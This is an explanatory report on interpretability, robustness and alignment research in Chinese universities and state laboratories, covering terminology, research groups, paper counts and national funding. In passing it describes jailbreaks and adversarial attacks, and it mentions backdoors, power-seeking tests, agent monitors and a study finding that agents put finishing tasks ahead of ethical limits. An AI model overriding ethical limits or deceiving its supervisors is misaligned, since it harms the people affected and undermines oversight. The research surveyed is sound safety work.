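# Research on neural network interpretability and safety in Chinese academia

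## What do the terms mean, and which institutions count as Chinese academia?

Universities and state-backed laboratories in China do a lot of research on three connected problems: interpretability (why neural networks give the outputs they give), robustness (how they fail when disturbed or attacked) and alignment (how to make them follow human intentions). Neural networks underlie image recognition, machine translation and chatbots, so this research is relevant to most of the AI now in use. Chinese groups at first worked mainly on networks that classify images, and since 2023 they have moved towards large language models, which produce text.

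### Networks, parameters and training

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the output a score for each label the network can give, such as "cat" or "lorry". The calculation runs in layers. Each layer multiplies its input x by a set of weights W, adds constants b, and applies a simple non-linear function σ, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. The layer's output is the list h = σ(Wx + b).

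The weights and constants are the network's parameters, which stay fixed once training ends. The numbers in h are activations, which change with every input. For example, if a unit has weights 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5, the input (1, 0) gives 2 − 0.5, an activation of 1.5. The input (0, 1) gives −1.5, which the function turns into 0. A large language model has billions of parameters, and anyone who has the file can read them all, but doing so explains almost nothing because nobody chose them one by one.

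Developers set a network's parameters by training it. They start from random values, run the network on an example, and measure its error with a formula called the loss. They then compute which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, make those changes, and repeat the procedure a very large number of times.

A language model's training examples are stretches of text, divided into words or pieces of words (tokens). At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the loss for that token is 0.69, whereas a probability of 0.9 would give a loss of 0.11. A model trained this way continues text well but answers questions unreliably, so developers then train it on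 sample answers and often add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which one they prefer, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the second network scores highly.

Almost all language models are transformers, which have attention layers that let the activations at one token use information from those at earlier tokens. Researchers need a model's parameters to record its activations, and many companies keep those parameters private, so academics outside the companies mostly study open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. An open-weight model may also be a frontier model, a general-purpose system near the limit of current capability.

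### Interpretability, robustness and alignment

Attribution is one way to explain a neural network's output. It gives each part of the input a share of the responsibility. Suppose a network that classifies film reviews gives "The plot was not good" a 10 per cent chance of being favourable. The simplest attribution method deletes a word and runs the network again. If the figure rises to 90 per cent without "not", then "not" had lowered it by 80 points. Deleting "good" instead might raise the figure to 50 per cent, which would make a word of praise responsible for a bad score. The two words act jointly, and one number per word cannot show that. Chinese research on game-theoretic interactions starts from this problem.

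Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the parts of the network that handle the negation. They record the activations for "not good" and for "very good", copy one component's activations from one run into the other, and check whether the verdict flips. If only a handful of components flip it, they are a candidate circuit, a connected set of parts that carries out one task. A single activation usually takes part in many unrelated patterns, so researchers often first separate the activations into recognisable features, commonly with a tool called a sparse autoencoder.

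Robustness is the degree to which a model keeps behaving correctly when its inputs are disturbed or chosen by an attacker. In the standard example, an attacker changes every pixel in a photograph of a cat by an amount too small to see, and the network then answers "lorry". Formally, given an input x, the attacker looks for a disturbance δ, with no entry larger in absolute value than some small ε, such that the network's answer for x + δ differs from its answer for x. The attacker can search for δ with the same mathematics used in training, but changes the input to raise the loss. The usual attack on chatbots is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to give an answer its developers trained it to refuse.

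Alignment means making a model's behaviour follow what people intend and value. If the people comparing answers during RLHF tend to favour confident ones, the model will learn to sound confident even when it is wrong. This problem arises without an attack or a fault in the training process, because the raters reward something other than what they want.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

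Chinese writers call the wider field 人工智能安全 (*réngōng zhìnéng ānquán*). The first four characters mean "artificial intelligence". The last two, 安全, can mean "safety" or "security", which are different subjects in engineering. Following the computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby, Zhao (2026) writes in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same") that safety concerns the harm a system may do to its environment, while security concerns the harm the environment may do to the system. For example, it is a safety problem if a car's vision software misjudges a scene although no part has failed, and a security problem if someone attacks that software remotely.

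Zhao, of Wuhan University's school of cyber science, argues that the shared word leads to practical mistakes. In one example, the makers of a self-driving car argue that they have a countermeasure for every hazard they identified. An attacker could invalidate that argument by bypassing the signature check on software updates and changing a threshold in the vision system. Reviewers who see this only as a 安全 problem may check whether the list of hazards is complete without asking for an analysis of possible attackers. Zhao proposes using a separate word for security, 安保 (*ānbǎo*), in new papers and textbooks, but would leave the names of laws and standards unchanged. He concedes that established usage is the strongest objection.

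The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with a stronger emphasis on crime and national security. A common Chinese translation of the old name, 人工智能安全研究所, also fits the new one because 安全 can mean either "safety" or "security", so a Chinese reader could miss the change.

Separate words for safety and security would not fully settle what the terms mean, because even careful writers distinguish them differently. *The State of AI Safety in China* (Concordia AI, 2024), a survey by a Beijing-based organisation that follows the field, defines safety as protection against broadly harmful consequences, including misuse, and security as protection of AI systems from attack and compromise. The survey includes some topics that fall under both.

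| Topic | Zhao | Concordia AI's 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents without an attacker | Safety | In scope |
| Inputs built to fool a model | Security | In scope, as robustness |
| Deliberate misuse of a model | Security | In scope |
| Protection of model weights | Security | Out of scope |
| Data security | Security | Out of scope |

Researchers disagree about whether robustness, one of the main Chinese research areas, belongs to safety or security. English also blurs the two terms, though less than Chinese does. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) points out that technical and policy writers often use them interchangeably, and that the *International AI Safety Report* counts preventing malicious use as safety.

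Counts of papers or institutions depend heavily on the search term. A search for 人工智能安全 returns work on data protection and network defence as well as alignment, while a count based on the English "AI safety" may leave out most of the first two. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a late 2024 study of Chinese bodies that resemble the British and American AI safety institutes, used the Chinese term in its searches and then had to specify which kind of safety work each institution did.

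English texts on Chinese AI policy need the same care, because they switch between "safety" and "security". TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, issued its *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* in September 2024. The official English version has "safety" in its title, but its first principle is "equal emphasis on development and security". DataGuidance's *China* (2024), a short legal notice, refers to a "safety" framework in its headline and a "Security" framework in its text. The term also covers a wide range of risks. Those listed in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* include poor explainability, adversarial attacks, leaks of personal data, flawed chips, deepfake fraud and, at the extreme, AI that escapes human control.

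Later versions of the framework covered a wider range of risks. Version 2.0, released in September 2025, added a class of indirect risks to society and the environment, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that version 2.0 reflected growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control, alongside the Communist Party's long-standing attention to "information content". Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, covered a version 3.0 in September 2026. TC260's priorities for 2026, listed in *AI Safety in China #26*, also include the safety of AI agents and guardrails alongside data security and personal information.

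Foreign readers most easily misread "information content", since political control of what a model writes also counts as 安全. FlagEval, a test platform run by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has a category for "safety and values". According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, it checks whether a model will help with cyberattacks, disclose private information, or "maliciously slander[] the CCP". A good total score on such a test could reflect restraint about harmful requests or about political content. The national standard for generative AI services, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has been in force since November 2025. Its full English title translates 安全 as both "security" and "safety", since it continues with "Basic Safety Requirements".

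Translators differ on whether to write "safety" or "security". DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a think-tank white paper uses "AI Security" in its title and headings, although the discussion opens with Asimov's laws of robotics and public fears about AI itself. Ding's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* uses "safety/security", as does Concordia AI in ambiguous cases. Below, "safety" means harm done by AI, "security" means protection of AI systems from attack, and "safety/security" marks a Chinese text that doesn't specify which it means. Robustness is in scope under either term.

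### Which institutions and papers count

"Chinese academia" here means the universities of mainland China and Hong Kong, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the state-backed laboratories. The Academy is a national research organisation whose many institutes include the Institute of Automation, which works on AI. *AI Safety in China #19* lists that institute, Peking University and Tsinghua University among the founders of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes abroad.

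State-backed laboratories are non-university research institutes founded or funded by government. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes three: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Peng Cheng Lab and Shanghai AI Laboratory. The city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology fund the Beijing academy. These laboratories publish research much as university departments do, and they also help develop large models, which few departments can afford to do. Excluding them would leave out some of the most active authors in the field, and the remaining institutions would still not be independent of the state. The same study cites Fedasiuk and colleagues, who found that the Party has extensive control over the administration, staffing and research priorities of Chinese universities.

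This report does not count government think tanks or standards committees as Chinese academia. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, part of the industry ministry, tests models and writes influential reports, but it is treated here as a source of policy. Research by company teams counts only when they write it with an academic institution. Concordia AI's 2024 list of key research groups consisted mostly of university groups, but also included Microsoft Research Asia and a team at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Under the rule used here, a paper by ByteDance staff alone does not count. An interpretability paper that Microsoft's researchers wrote in late 2023, described in *AI Safety in China #5*, does count because they wrote it with the University of Science and Technology of China.

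This report includes Hong Kong's universities because their researchers work on the same problems as mainland researchers, often in collaboration with them. Concordia AI also included them, citing Ma Yi's group at the University of Hong Kong, which designs networks in which every step has a mathematical interpretation.

Papers with authors in several countries need a further rule. Concordia AI included papers with a "substantial contribution from Chinese authors", a phrase that could refer to nationality, work location or employer. The choice matters for groups such as the ByteDance team, which Concordia AI listed as Chinese but left off the map of Chinese research sites because the people who did the work were in the United States.

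A paper counts here if at least one of the researchers who led it holds a post at a Chinese university or another institution in scope, regardless of anyone's citizenship. If other leaders work abroad, the paper is joint work and both sides get credit. A Stanford paper by Chinese citizens does not count, nor does a paper to which a Chinese university contributed only a minor author. Machine learning papers usually list supervisors last, and Concordia AI identified its key groups from the last two or three names. This convention is a rough guide, since the order of names is weak evidence of who had the idea. Other published counts use different rules, so their totals are not directly comparable.

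### The starting point in 2023

Concordia AI published its first survey of the field on 23 October 2023 and identified at least thirteen notable laboratories with recent work on safety. The field was strongest in robustness, where its results drew attention from researchers abroad. Several groups had worked extensively on interpretability, particularly for computer vision. Alignment work was mostly on variants of RLHF. Chinese researchers had also begun to write safety tests for Chinese language models, though these did not cover dangerous capabilities such as help with weapons. Interest was rising quickly. *AI Safety in China #4*, from the same weeks, reported three new Chinese surveys of alignment and evaluation.

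Access to models probably explains part of this pattern. A university group can train an image classifier on its own machines and study how it works, whereas capable open-weight language models had only recently begun to appear. Any laboratory building a usable chatbot needed RLHF, so research on it served product development as well as safety.

By May 2024 Concordia AI was describing Chinese work on the interpretability of frontier models as "relatively lacking". That judgement depends partly on the scope of its survey, which covered only papers on frontier models, mainly large general-purpose ones. Its compilers acknowledged that much Chinese interpretability research dealt with smaller networks, so a group that had spent years explaining image classifiers would not have appeared in it. The finding is good evidence that little of this research had yet reached the largest models, but it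 is a poor measure of how much interpretability research China had overall.

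## Who does the research, and how much of it is there?

Concordia AI keeps the best running count of Chinese safety research, a database of technical papers by Chinese authors on frontier AI safety since April 2023. In the 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, it reported an average of six papers a month over the first seven months and nearly 15 a month over the next six. In its newsletter *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), it reported a total of over 700 papers by November 2025.

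Concordia AI released a new edition of the report on 14 July 2026, along with a website for exploring the database. The edition, by Gabriel Wagner, Erik Lindblad, Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse, covers July 2025 to June 2026. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), a podcast episode about its host's two weeks in China that July, cites the website's figure of 50 to 60 papers a month for mid-2026.

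| Period | Papers a month | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| April to October 2023 | 6 | Concordia AI's average |
| November 2023 to April 2024 | Nearly 15 | Concordia AI's average |
| May 2024 to November 2025 | About 30 | Estimate from the running total |
| Mid-2026 | 50 to 60 | Concordia AI's website, as read by The Cognitive Revolution |

The third row's estimate of about 30 papers a month is based on the total of 700. Six papers a month for seven months and 15 a month for six months add up to about 130, which leaves roughly 570 for the following 19 months.

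Output therefore grew eightfold to tenfold in three years, doubling about every eleven months. The podcast's host said it had grown more than tenfold, but he started from "a couple" of papers a month in 2023, which is below Concordia AI's figure. For an American comparison, he got estimates from two chatbots, which ranged from 50 to a few hundred papers a month for the United States, or for the English-speaking countries together. The range is so wide that American output could be roughly equal to China's or much larger.

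### What the count leaves out

Concordia AI counts only papers on frontier models, among which it includes models for scientific research. In 2024 its examples of general-purpose frontier models began with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and it excluded GPT-3, released in 2020. It also excluded narrow systems that pose little danger, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo. It wanted a clearly defined set of papers that it could classify with confidence.

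Concordia AI's rule probably undercounts interpretability more than any other subject. Papers on jailbreaks or RLHF usually qualify because they need a language model. Researchers who want to explain a network in detail have good reason to pick a small one, because many of their methods run the network repeatedly on altered inputs. For example, testing every combination of input variables takes about a thousand runs for 10 variables and about a million for 20. Zhang Quanshi's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University developed much of the game-theoretic account of neural networks on image classifiers and other small models, and none of that work counts under the rule. The rule would also exclude much of the early Western work on circuits, which used GPT-2, a smaller and older model than GPT-3, so it isn't biased against China in particular.

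The rule also affects the trend. Suppose a team publishes five papers a year on attacks against image classifiers and then switches to attacks against chatbots. It does no more safety research than before, but the database gains five papers a year. Many Chinese groups have made this switch since 2023, so some of the growth comes from groups changing topics. It is hard to tell how much without a matching count of papers on small models.

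Concordia AI's totals overstate academic output in one respect, because they include papers that companies wrote on their own. For example, ByteDance's team published on watermarking (hiding a statistical mark in generated text) and unlearning (making a model forget chosen material).

### Which subjects the papers cover

Concordia AI sorts its papers into six research directions, adapting a scheme by the American researcher Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues:

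- alignment
- robustness
- systemic safety, which covers wider risks such as cyberattacks, deepfakes and the misuse of AI in science
- evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities
- interpretability
- other monitoring, such as the detection of hidden triggers planted in a model

In May 2024 alignment was the largest of the six main research directions, and interpretability had a much smaller share than the others. The compilers picked out only two lines of interpretability work, Ma Yi's in Hong Kong and one at Peking University's Computer Vision and Digital Art Lab. The Peking University lab had decoded a language model's representation of other people's beliefs from the model's activations.

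Earlier Chinese safety tests mostly covered toxic language, bias and forbidden content. By spring 2024, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tianjin University had written tests for biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and power-seeking. By the end of 2024, Concordia AI's database included more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations, and at least three government-backed institutions had published evaluations of frontier models.

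Interpretability research on large models has become easier to find since then. The host of The Cognitive Revolution thought it was increasing and named two papers from March 2026, *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models* and *SafeSeek*. Concordia AI's newsletter from that spring listed the first among twelve recent technical papers, along with a Peking University paper on hidden safety mechanisms in trained models. The editors chose the twelve as highlights, with agent safety as their main theme, so the two interpretability papers among them don't show what share of the field is interpretability research.

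Overlap between research directions adds to the uncertainty. A paper that finds and strengthens the part of a model responsible for refusing harmful requests uses interpretability methods for alignment, so it could be counted as either. As more Chinese groups use internal analysis to repair models, the measured share of interpretability will depend more on how the compilers classify such papers.

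### How Concordia AI chose its key groups

To find the most active groups, Concordia AI looked at the last two or three authors on each paper, whom it called "anchor" authors. Eleven groups qualified in 2024 because at least one of their members was an anchor author on three or more papers in the database.

The list had named 13 groups in October 2023. It got shorter because Concordia AI tightened its criteria, even though its data showed more Chinese groups taking an interest in safety over the same months. It dropped five groups with too few recent papers, combined the entries for two Tsinghua groups with the same leader, and added four new groups.

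A threshold of three papers favours large laboratories, because their senior professors appear on many papers a year. The database is biased towards large models, so the list is too. It is therefore a guide to who was publishing steadily on frontier models in 2023 and 2024, not a ranking of Chinese safety research.

Concordia AI also tried to judge the quality of the groups' leaders. In eight of the eleven groups, an anchor author had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a leading conference, or ranked in the top 2 per cent of their field by citations. The compilers called these measures incomplete and lagging. The measures mostly reward earlier work on other subjects, so they show that established researchers had moved into safety but are little help in judging the safety papers.

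Most of the eleven groups were in universities. In the United States, much of the early work on AI safety came from small nonprofit organisations funded by a few wealthy donors. The host of The Cognitive Revolution found hardly any such organisations in China, where nonprofits need official approval and tend to provide conventional services. He thought that Chinese universities had taken up AI safety faster than American ones, though more slowly than American nonprofits. This is one visitor's impression, but it fits Concordia AI's list. Because most of the groups are in universities, the typical Chinese safety researcher is a professor with students and a publication record to maintain.

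### The main groups, city by city

Most of the groups are in Beijing and Shanghai. The table lists the main ones, with examples of each one's work. It draws mostly on Concordia AI's 2024 report and 2026 newsletter.

| City | Group | Typical safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | Tsinghua University, Conversational AI group (Huang Minlie) | Safety of chatbots |
| Beijing | Tsinghua University, Statistical AI and Learning Group (Zhu Jun) | Attacks through images; jailbreaks of teams of agents |
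| Beijing | Peking University, alignment team (Yang Yaodong) | Safer forms of RLHF; correction of model answers |
| Beijing | Peking University, Computer Vision and Digital Art Lab | Reading beliefs from a model's activations |
| Beijing | Chinese Academy of Sciences, Institute of Automation (Zeng Yi) | Ethics, governance and long-term alignment |
| Shanghai | Shanghai AI Laboratory (Zhou Bowen) | Safety tests; monitoring of agents; interpretability |
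| Shanghai | Fudan University, natural language processing group | Alignment of agents; watermarking; safe use of tools |
| Shanghai | Fudan University, computer science department (Yang Min) | Automated tests of agents |
| Shanghai | Shanghai Jiao Tong University (Zhang Quanshi) | Game-theoretic interpretability |
| Shanghai | Shanghai Jiao Tong University, AI Security Lab | Risks of AI agents in science |
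| Tianjin | Tianjin University, natural language processing laboratory (Xiong Deyi) | Values across languages; tests for power-seeking |
| Hangzhou | Zhejiang University | Keeping a model safe through further training |
| Hong Kong | University of Hong Kong (Ma Yi) | Networks that are interpretable by design |

The large universities have several groups that work separately. At Tsinghua, the table includes Huang's and Zhu's groups, and Concordia AI added a third laboratory, for natural language processing, to its list in 2024. Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research has also published on the alignment of agents. Safety is still a small part of these universities' work. Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences gave AI safety a separate section in its *IIIS Academic Newsletter* (2026) for the first half of the year, but that section covers three pages, compared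 with 13 each for large models and for robotics. The newsletter lists computer security under another field, so at least this Chinese institution treats the two subjects separately.

Yang Yaodong's team at Peking University is the clearest example of a group that specialises in alignment. Peking University's *LLM Safety Alignment Center* credits it with a training algorithm (Safe RLHF), a dataset (BeaverTails) and a system called Aligner. Shanghai AI Laboratory covers a wider range of subjects. Its recent work includes a monitor that diagnoses why an agent behaved unsafely, a test of models used in science, and the study of moral indifference mentioned above. Its director, Zhou Bowen, proposed in 2024 that safety and capability should rise together along a "45-degree line". According to The Cognitive Revolution, this has become the organising idea of the Chinese field.

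Interpretability research has no single centre. The groups in the table that work on it are in three cities, at Peking University in Beijing, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Shanghai Jiao Tong University in Shanghai, and the University of Hong Kong. They start from quite different ideas.

Work on the safety of language models has also spread well beyond the institutions in the table. A paper from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the telephone company China Mobile, listed in Concordia AI's newsletter, found that agents tend to put finishing a task ahead of ethical limits. The newsletter also listed a paper on defences against jailbreaks from the National University of Defense Technology. That university belongs to the Chinese military, which matters to any foreign group considering working with it. Many papers have authors at several institutions, so adding up each institution's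 papers would count some of them more than once. For example, a paper on keeping models safe during further training came from Zhejiang University, Sun Yat-sen University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and would be counted three times.

### The Beijing Key Laboratory

New institutions don't always lead to new research. Shanghai's city government set up a laboratory for AI safety and governance in July 2024, but by the end of the year Concordia AI had seen no further news of its activity. Beijing's government founded a similar body that September, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI). The institute says it monitors and evaluates risks, develops safeguards and is working with partners on "Safe AI Foundational Models".

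A second Beijing body, the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment, followed on 29 March 2025. The Institute of Automation leads it, and the other members are Peking University and Beijing Normal University. Superalignment means aligning AI systems that are more capable than the people who supervise them. Beijing Normal University's *Laboratory Profile* lists over 50 researchers, in fields that include AI, cognitive psychology, brain science, ethics and systems science. The laboratory opened as one of seven in a city programme for AI safety and governance. Another of these laboratories works on AI safety and standards.

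The laboratory's most distinctive aim is to combine alignment through "external supervision" with alignment through "internal mechanism". The weakness of external supervision, such as RLHF, is that people can't reliably judge work they don't understand, which is the central difficulty of superalignment. An internal mechanism would presumably be built into the system and make it behave well without a judge. That would explain why the laboratory wants psychologists and brain scientists, who study how people come to care about others.

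Most of the people at the Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment already had other posts. Its director, Zeng Yi, is a professor at the Institute of Automation and the founding dean of Beijing-AISI, according to RAI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng*. Beijing Normal University's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established* lists the deputy director, psychology professor Liu Chao, with three colleagues from the same university. The laboratory therefore looks more like a way to organise existing researchers than a large addition to their number, and counting it, Beijing-AISI and the Institute of Automation as three independent teams would overestimate the size of the field. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call the emergence of the China AI Safety and Development Association,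 which Beijing-AISI helped to found, a pivotal moment for Chinese governance of frontier AI.

### Tsinghua's AI safety hub

The newest centre devoted to safety is the Qingzhi AI Safety Hub (清智人工智能安全枢纽) at the College of AI, which Tsinghua University founded in 2024. Tsinghua announced on 21 July 2026 that it had held the hub's launch ceremony alongside an international symposium on AI safety. The host of The Cognitive Revolution attended the event a few days before the announcement and found no English coverage of it.

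He said the hub has a founding board of five, including a European professor who is moving to Tsinghua to help lead it. The hub plans to host foreign researchers in Beijing for residencies and to pay for its students to visit similar hubs abroad. Speakers named Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI as their models. These are shared workplaces where researchers from different organisations exchange ideas, and the speakers had counted about 16 of them worldwide.

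The research presented that day followed Western work closely and openly. Presenters' slides credited their sources of inspiration with logos, including those of the UK's AI Security Institute and of Apollo Research and METR, two organisations that test models for dangerous behaviour. The Beijing Key Laboratory advertises its own "Beijing Approach", whereas the Tsinghua hub wants to join an existing international network. A foreign researcher looking for a first contact would probably find the hub easier to approach, if the residencies go ahead.

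The organisers said the money came from neither the government nor the university. The host thought it was philanthropic, though he admitted he didn't fully understand the arrangement. If he is right, the hub is an exception to his observation that Chinese donors avoid speculative causes.

### New entrants from mathematics and industry

Mathematicians have also taken an interest. On 11 October 2026 Shing-Tung Yau, a Fields Medallist who teaches at Tsinghua, launched an alliance of eight mathematical institutes. One of its six tasks is to support the interpretability and safety of AI with new theory from pure mathematics, according to *丘成桐数学与人工智能实验室联盟在清华大学成立* ("Yau Mathematics and AI Laboratory Alliance Founded at Tsinghua"; Cheng, 2026). The others include building a specialised model for mathematics and publishing a journal. The first laboratory is at Tsinghua, and the alliance plans others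 in Beijing, Shanghai, Nanjing, Shenzhen and Hong Kong. Its members will share computing power and models, which could help theorists who have had neither. However, little of this may go to interpretability, because the alliance's main purpose is to speed up mathematics with AI and to reduce China's dependence on foreign technology.

A month later, Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan and Alibaba agreed to set up a joint research centre. 钛媒体's *华中科技大学与阿里巴巴联合成立AI前沿安全研究中心* ("Huazhong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba Found Centre for Frontier AI Safety/Security") reports nine initial projects in four areas: attacks on large models and defences against them, agents and devices, software, and privacy-preserving data sharing. Most of this is security research. The work on attacks against large models would count under Concordia AI's rules, and probably some of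 the work on agents, but the projects on data and privacy would not.

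## Who pays for the research, and where is it published?

China spent 3.93 trillion yuan ($584.5 billion) on research and development in 2025, according to *China now spends 2.8% of its economy on research* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). Companies accounted for 77.4 per cent of that, government research institutes for 11.6 per cent and universities for 8.7 per cent. Basic research, which would include most theoretical work on neural networks, came to 283 billion yuan.

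None of these figures separates out AI safety. Elias Mercer noted the lack of funding figures for the subject in *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026). The best evidence is therefore funding agencies' calls for applications, which give grant sizes and describe the work the agencies want to fund.

### The national plan for explainable AI

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), a major funder of basic research, has a research plan on explainable and generalisable AI. The plan was taking applications by June 2022, under *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2022年度项目指南* ("Guide to the 2022 Projects of the Major Research Plan on Explainable and Generalisable Next-Generation AI Methods"). Grants from that round began in January 2023. The guides for 2023 to 2026 have the same title apart from the year.

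NSFC has kept the plan's aims almost unchanged, but the grants have changed much more. The plan starts from the premise that deep learning is fragile, hard to explain and dependent on large amounts of data. Its aims are to work out the basic principles of machine learning, build methods that combine learning with explicit rules, and use the results in science.

| Round | Exploratory grants | Larger grants | Integration grants | Total on offer (yuan) |
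|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20–25 of about 800,000 | 6–8 of about 3 million | None | 34–44 million |
| 2024 | About 25 of up to 800,000 | About 6 of about 3 million | None | Up to 38 million |
| 2025 | About 15 of about 400,000 | About 6 of about 3 million | About 3 of 8–12 million | 48–60 million |
| 2026 | None | About 5 of about 2 million | About 4 of 3–5 million | 22–30 million |

Each total is the number of grants multiplied by their size, and covers direct costs only. The 2023 round offered another 25 to 30 exploratory grants of about 800,000 yuan each. If it also offered as many larger grants as the rounds before and after it, the plan has offered about 200 million yuan in five years, or roughly $30 million. That is a small sum for a national programme, and much of it goes to applications in physics, chemistry and medicine.

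NSFC has moved from many small grants to a few large ones. Its exploratory grants, which suited a theorist with an untested idea and a couple of students, were gone by 2026. The eligibility rules also favour established researchers by requiring a senior professional title, which most early-career researchers don't have. Postdoctoral researchers, graduate students and anyone whose employer isn't registered with NSFC can't apply.

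The plan no longer lists attacks on neural networks as a topic. In 2022 NSFC invited work on "safe and reliable" AI, including adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), poisoned training data and backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model). It put similar work under privacy in 2023 and gave AI security its own heading in 2024, but the 2025 and 2026 guides don't have one.

NSFC may have moved the subject to a separate programme, which it announced in November 2024 in *“数据科学与人工智能前沿探索”专项项目申请指南* (2024) ("Guide to Applying for the Special Programme on Frontiers of Data Science and AI"). One of the programme's three aims is a "reliable and controllable" framework for AI governance and safety/security.

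### What "explainable" and "controllable" ask of researchers

NSFC mostly calls for research on building explainable systems, whereas interpretability researchers usually try to explain networks that are already trained. In 2023, for example, it wanted researchers to "break through the bottleneck of neural network models being unexplainable" by combining machine learning with symbolic computing, in which a program manipulates explicit facts and rules. Such a system would be explainable because people could read its facts and rules without needing to decode the rest.

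The plan also pays for theory about training. In 2024 and 2025, NSFC asked for research on why the error sometimes jumps during training and how language models learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. The second topic is the closest the plan comes to mechanistic interpretability. None of the five guides mentions sparse autoencoders or circuits, though a group could study either under a broader heading.

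By 2026, at least one grant for theoretical research also required a better model. This integration grant funds work to explain training dynamics, including why a model's error falls so regularly as the model gets larger. The winners must test their explanations on models with at least a billion parameters, then design a new architecture, train it on at least 30 billion tokens, and show that it beats a standard transformer.

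This grant is the only one of the 11 directions for 2026 that is mainly about why neural networks behave as they do. Seven are applications in science, medicine and engineering, such as the design of fusion reactors and aircraft engines. In these fields "explainable" usually means that parts of a model correspond to known physical quantities. Under a typical 2025 direction, researchers were to combine deep learning with physics models to reveal the mechanisms of chemical reactions, which may not explain much about the network itself.

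NSFC linked explainability to industrial needs before the plan. In its call *2020年度国家自然科学基金指南引导类原创探索* ("Guided Original Exploration under the 2020 NSFC Guide"), the foundation asked for a theory of explainable AI based on complexity science and listed the cleaner use of coal and oil among the national needs the theory might serve.

"Controllable" also has a narrower meaning than an English reader might expect. In the 2023 guide, it mostly describes numerical error. NSFC asked for privacy-preserving calculations "with controllable accuracy" and criticised AI methods for solving equations because their errors can't be controlled. The phrase "reliable and controllable" in the 2024 special programme is closer to human control over AI, but it appears only as a general aim. Searching Chinese grant calls for "controllable AI" will therefore turn up a good deal of numerical analysis.

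Officials find explainability hard to measure, which affects what they can demand. A draft call from the science ministry, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度第一批项目申报指南建议* ("Proposed Guide to the First Round of 2020 Projects"), included a topic on networks modelled on the brain. It required researchers to build a model of at least a million neurons, cut the labelled data it needed by an order of magnitude, and make its results explainable. The draft set no numerical target for explainability.

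A later draft, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南建议* (2022) ("Proposed Guide to the 2022 Projects"), included a topic on explainable models of how pupils learn, for which the ministry wanted at least 85 per cent accuracy in assessing and predicting pupils' results. An opaque model could meet that target as easily as an explainable one. Researchers under such a contract therefore have good reason to focus on accuracy, although the drafts alone can't show that they did.

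### Larger programmes and the money that must match them

Both drafts belong to Innovation 2030, a set of large national projects that the Ministry of Science and Technology launched to carry out state technology plans. The ministry set aside 560 million yuan for 22 tasks under the AI project in its *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度项目申报指南* ("Guide to Applying for the 2020 Projects"). It offered 534 million for 21 tasks in the 2021 guide and 472 million for 16 in the 2022 guide. Each round offered more than twice as much as NSFC's plan has in five years, but the money covers everything from chips to farming, and only a small part could have gone to explainability or safety.

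The tasks suit consortia. In 2020 a project could include up to ten institutions and last three to five years. For most applied tasks, the ministry also required two yuan from companies, local government or other partners for every yuan from the state. Two farming tasks in 2021 required four yuan for every one from the state.

The ministry exempted basic theory from the matching-funds rule in both years, but the rule still makes applied safety work depend on finding someone who will pay for it. A bank may pay for a fraud detector that resists attack, but it is less clear who would pay to find out whether a future model might deceive its supervisors.

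The 2022 round reserved 40 million yuan for up to eight projects led by young scientists, at no more than 5 million each, and included a task on legislation for trustworthy AI. A sister project covers brain science and brain-inspired computing. Its draft guide, *科技创新2030—“脑科学与类脑研究”重大项目2020年度项目申报指南* ("Guide to Applying for the 2020 Projects on Brain Science and Brain-Inspired Research"), exempted scientists under 40 from the usual content requirements and targets on some topics. This support for brain research helps explain why brain-inspired AI has a stronger base in China than its results on large models would suggest.

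The national programme for next-generation AI was open for applications again in June 2026. NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”* (2026) set out the rules for the university's staff. Project leaders must be 60 or younger, hold a doctorate or a senior title, and spend at least six months a year on the work. Researchers may take part in at most two projects at once across this and related national programmes. Foreign scientists may lead projects if a mainland institution employs them. Applicants must log in or ask their university for the full list of topics, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the new money is for safety.

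### Cities, state-backed laboratories and companies

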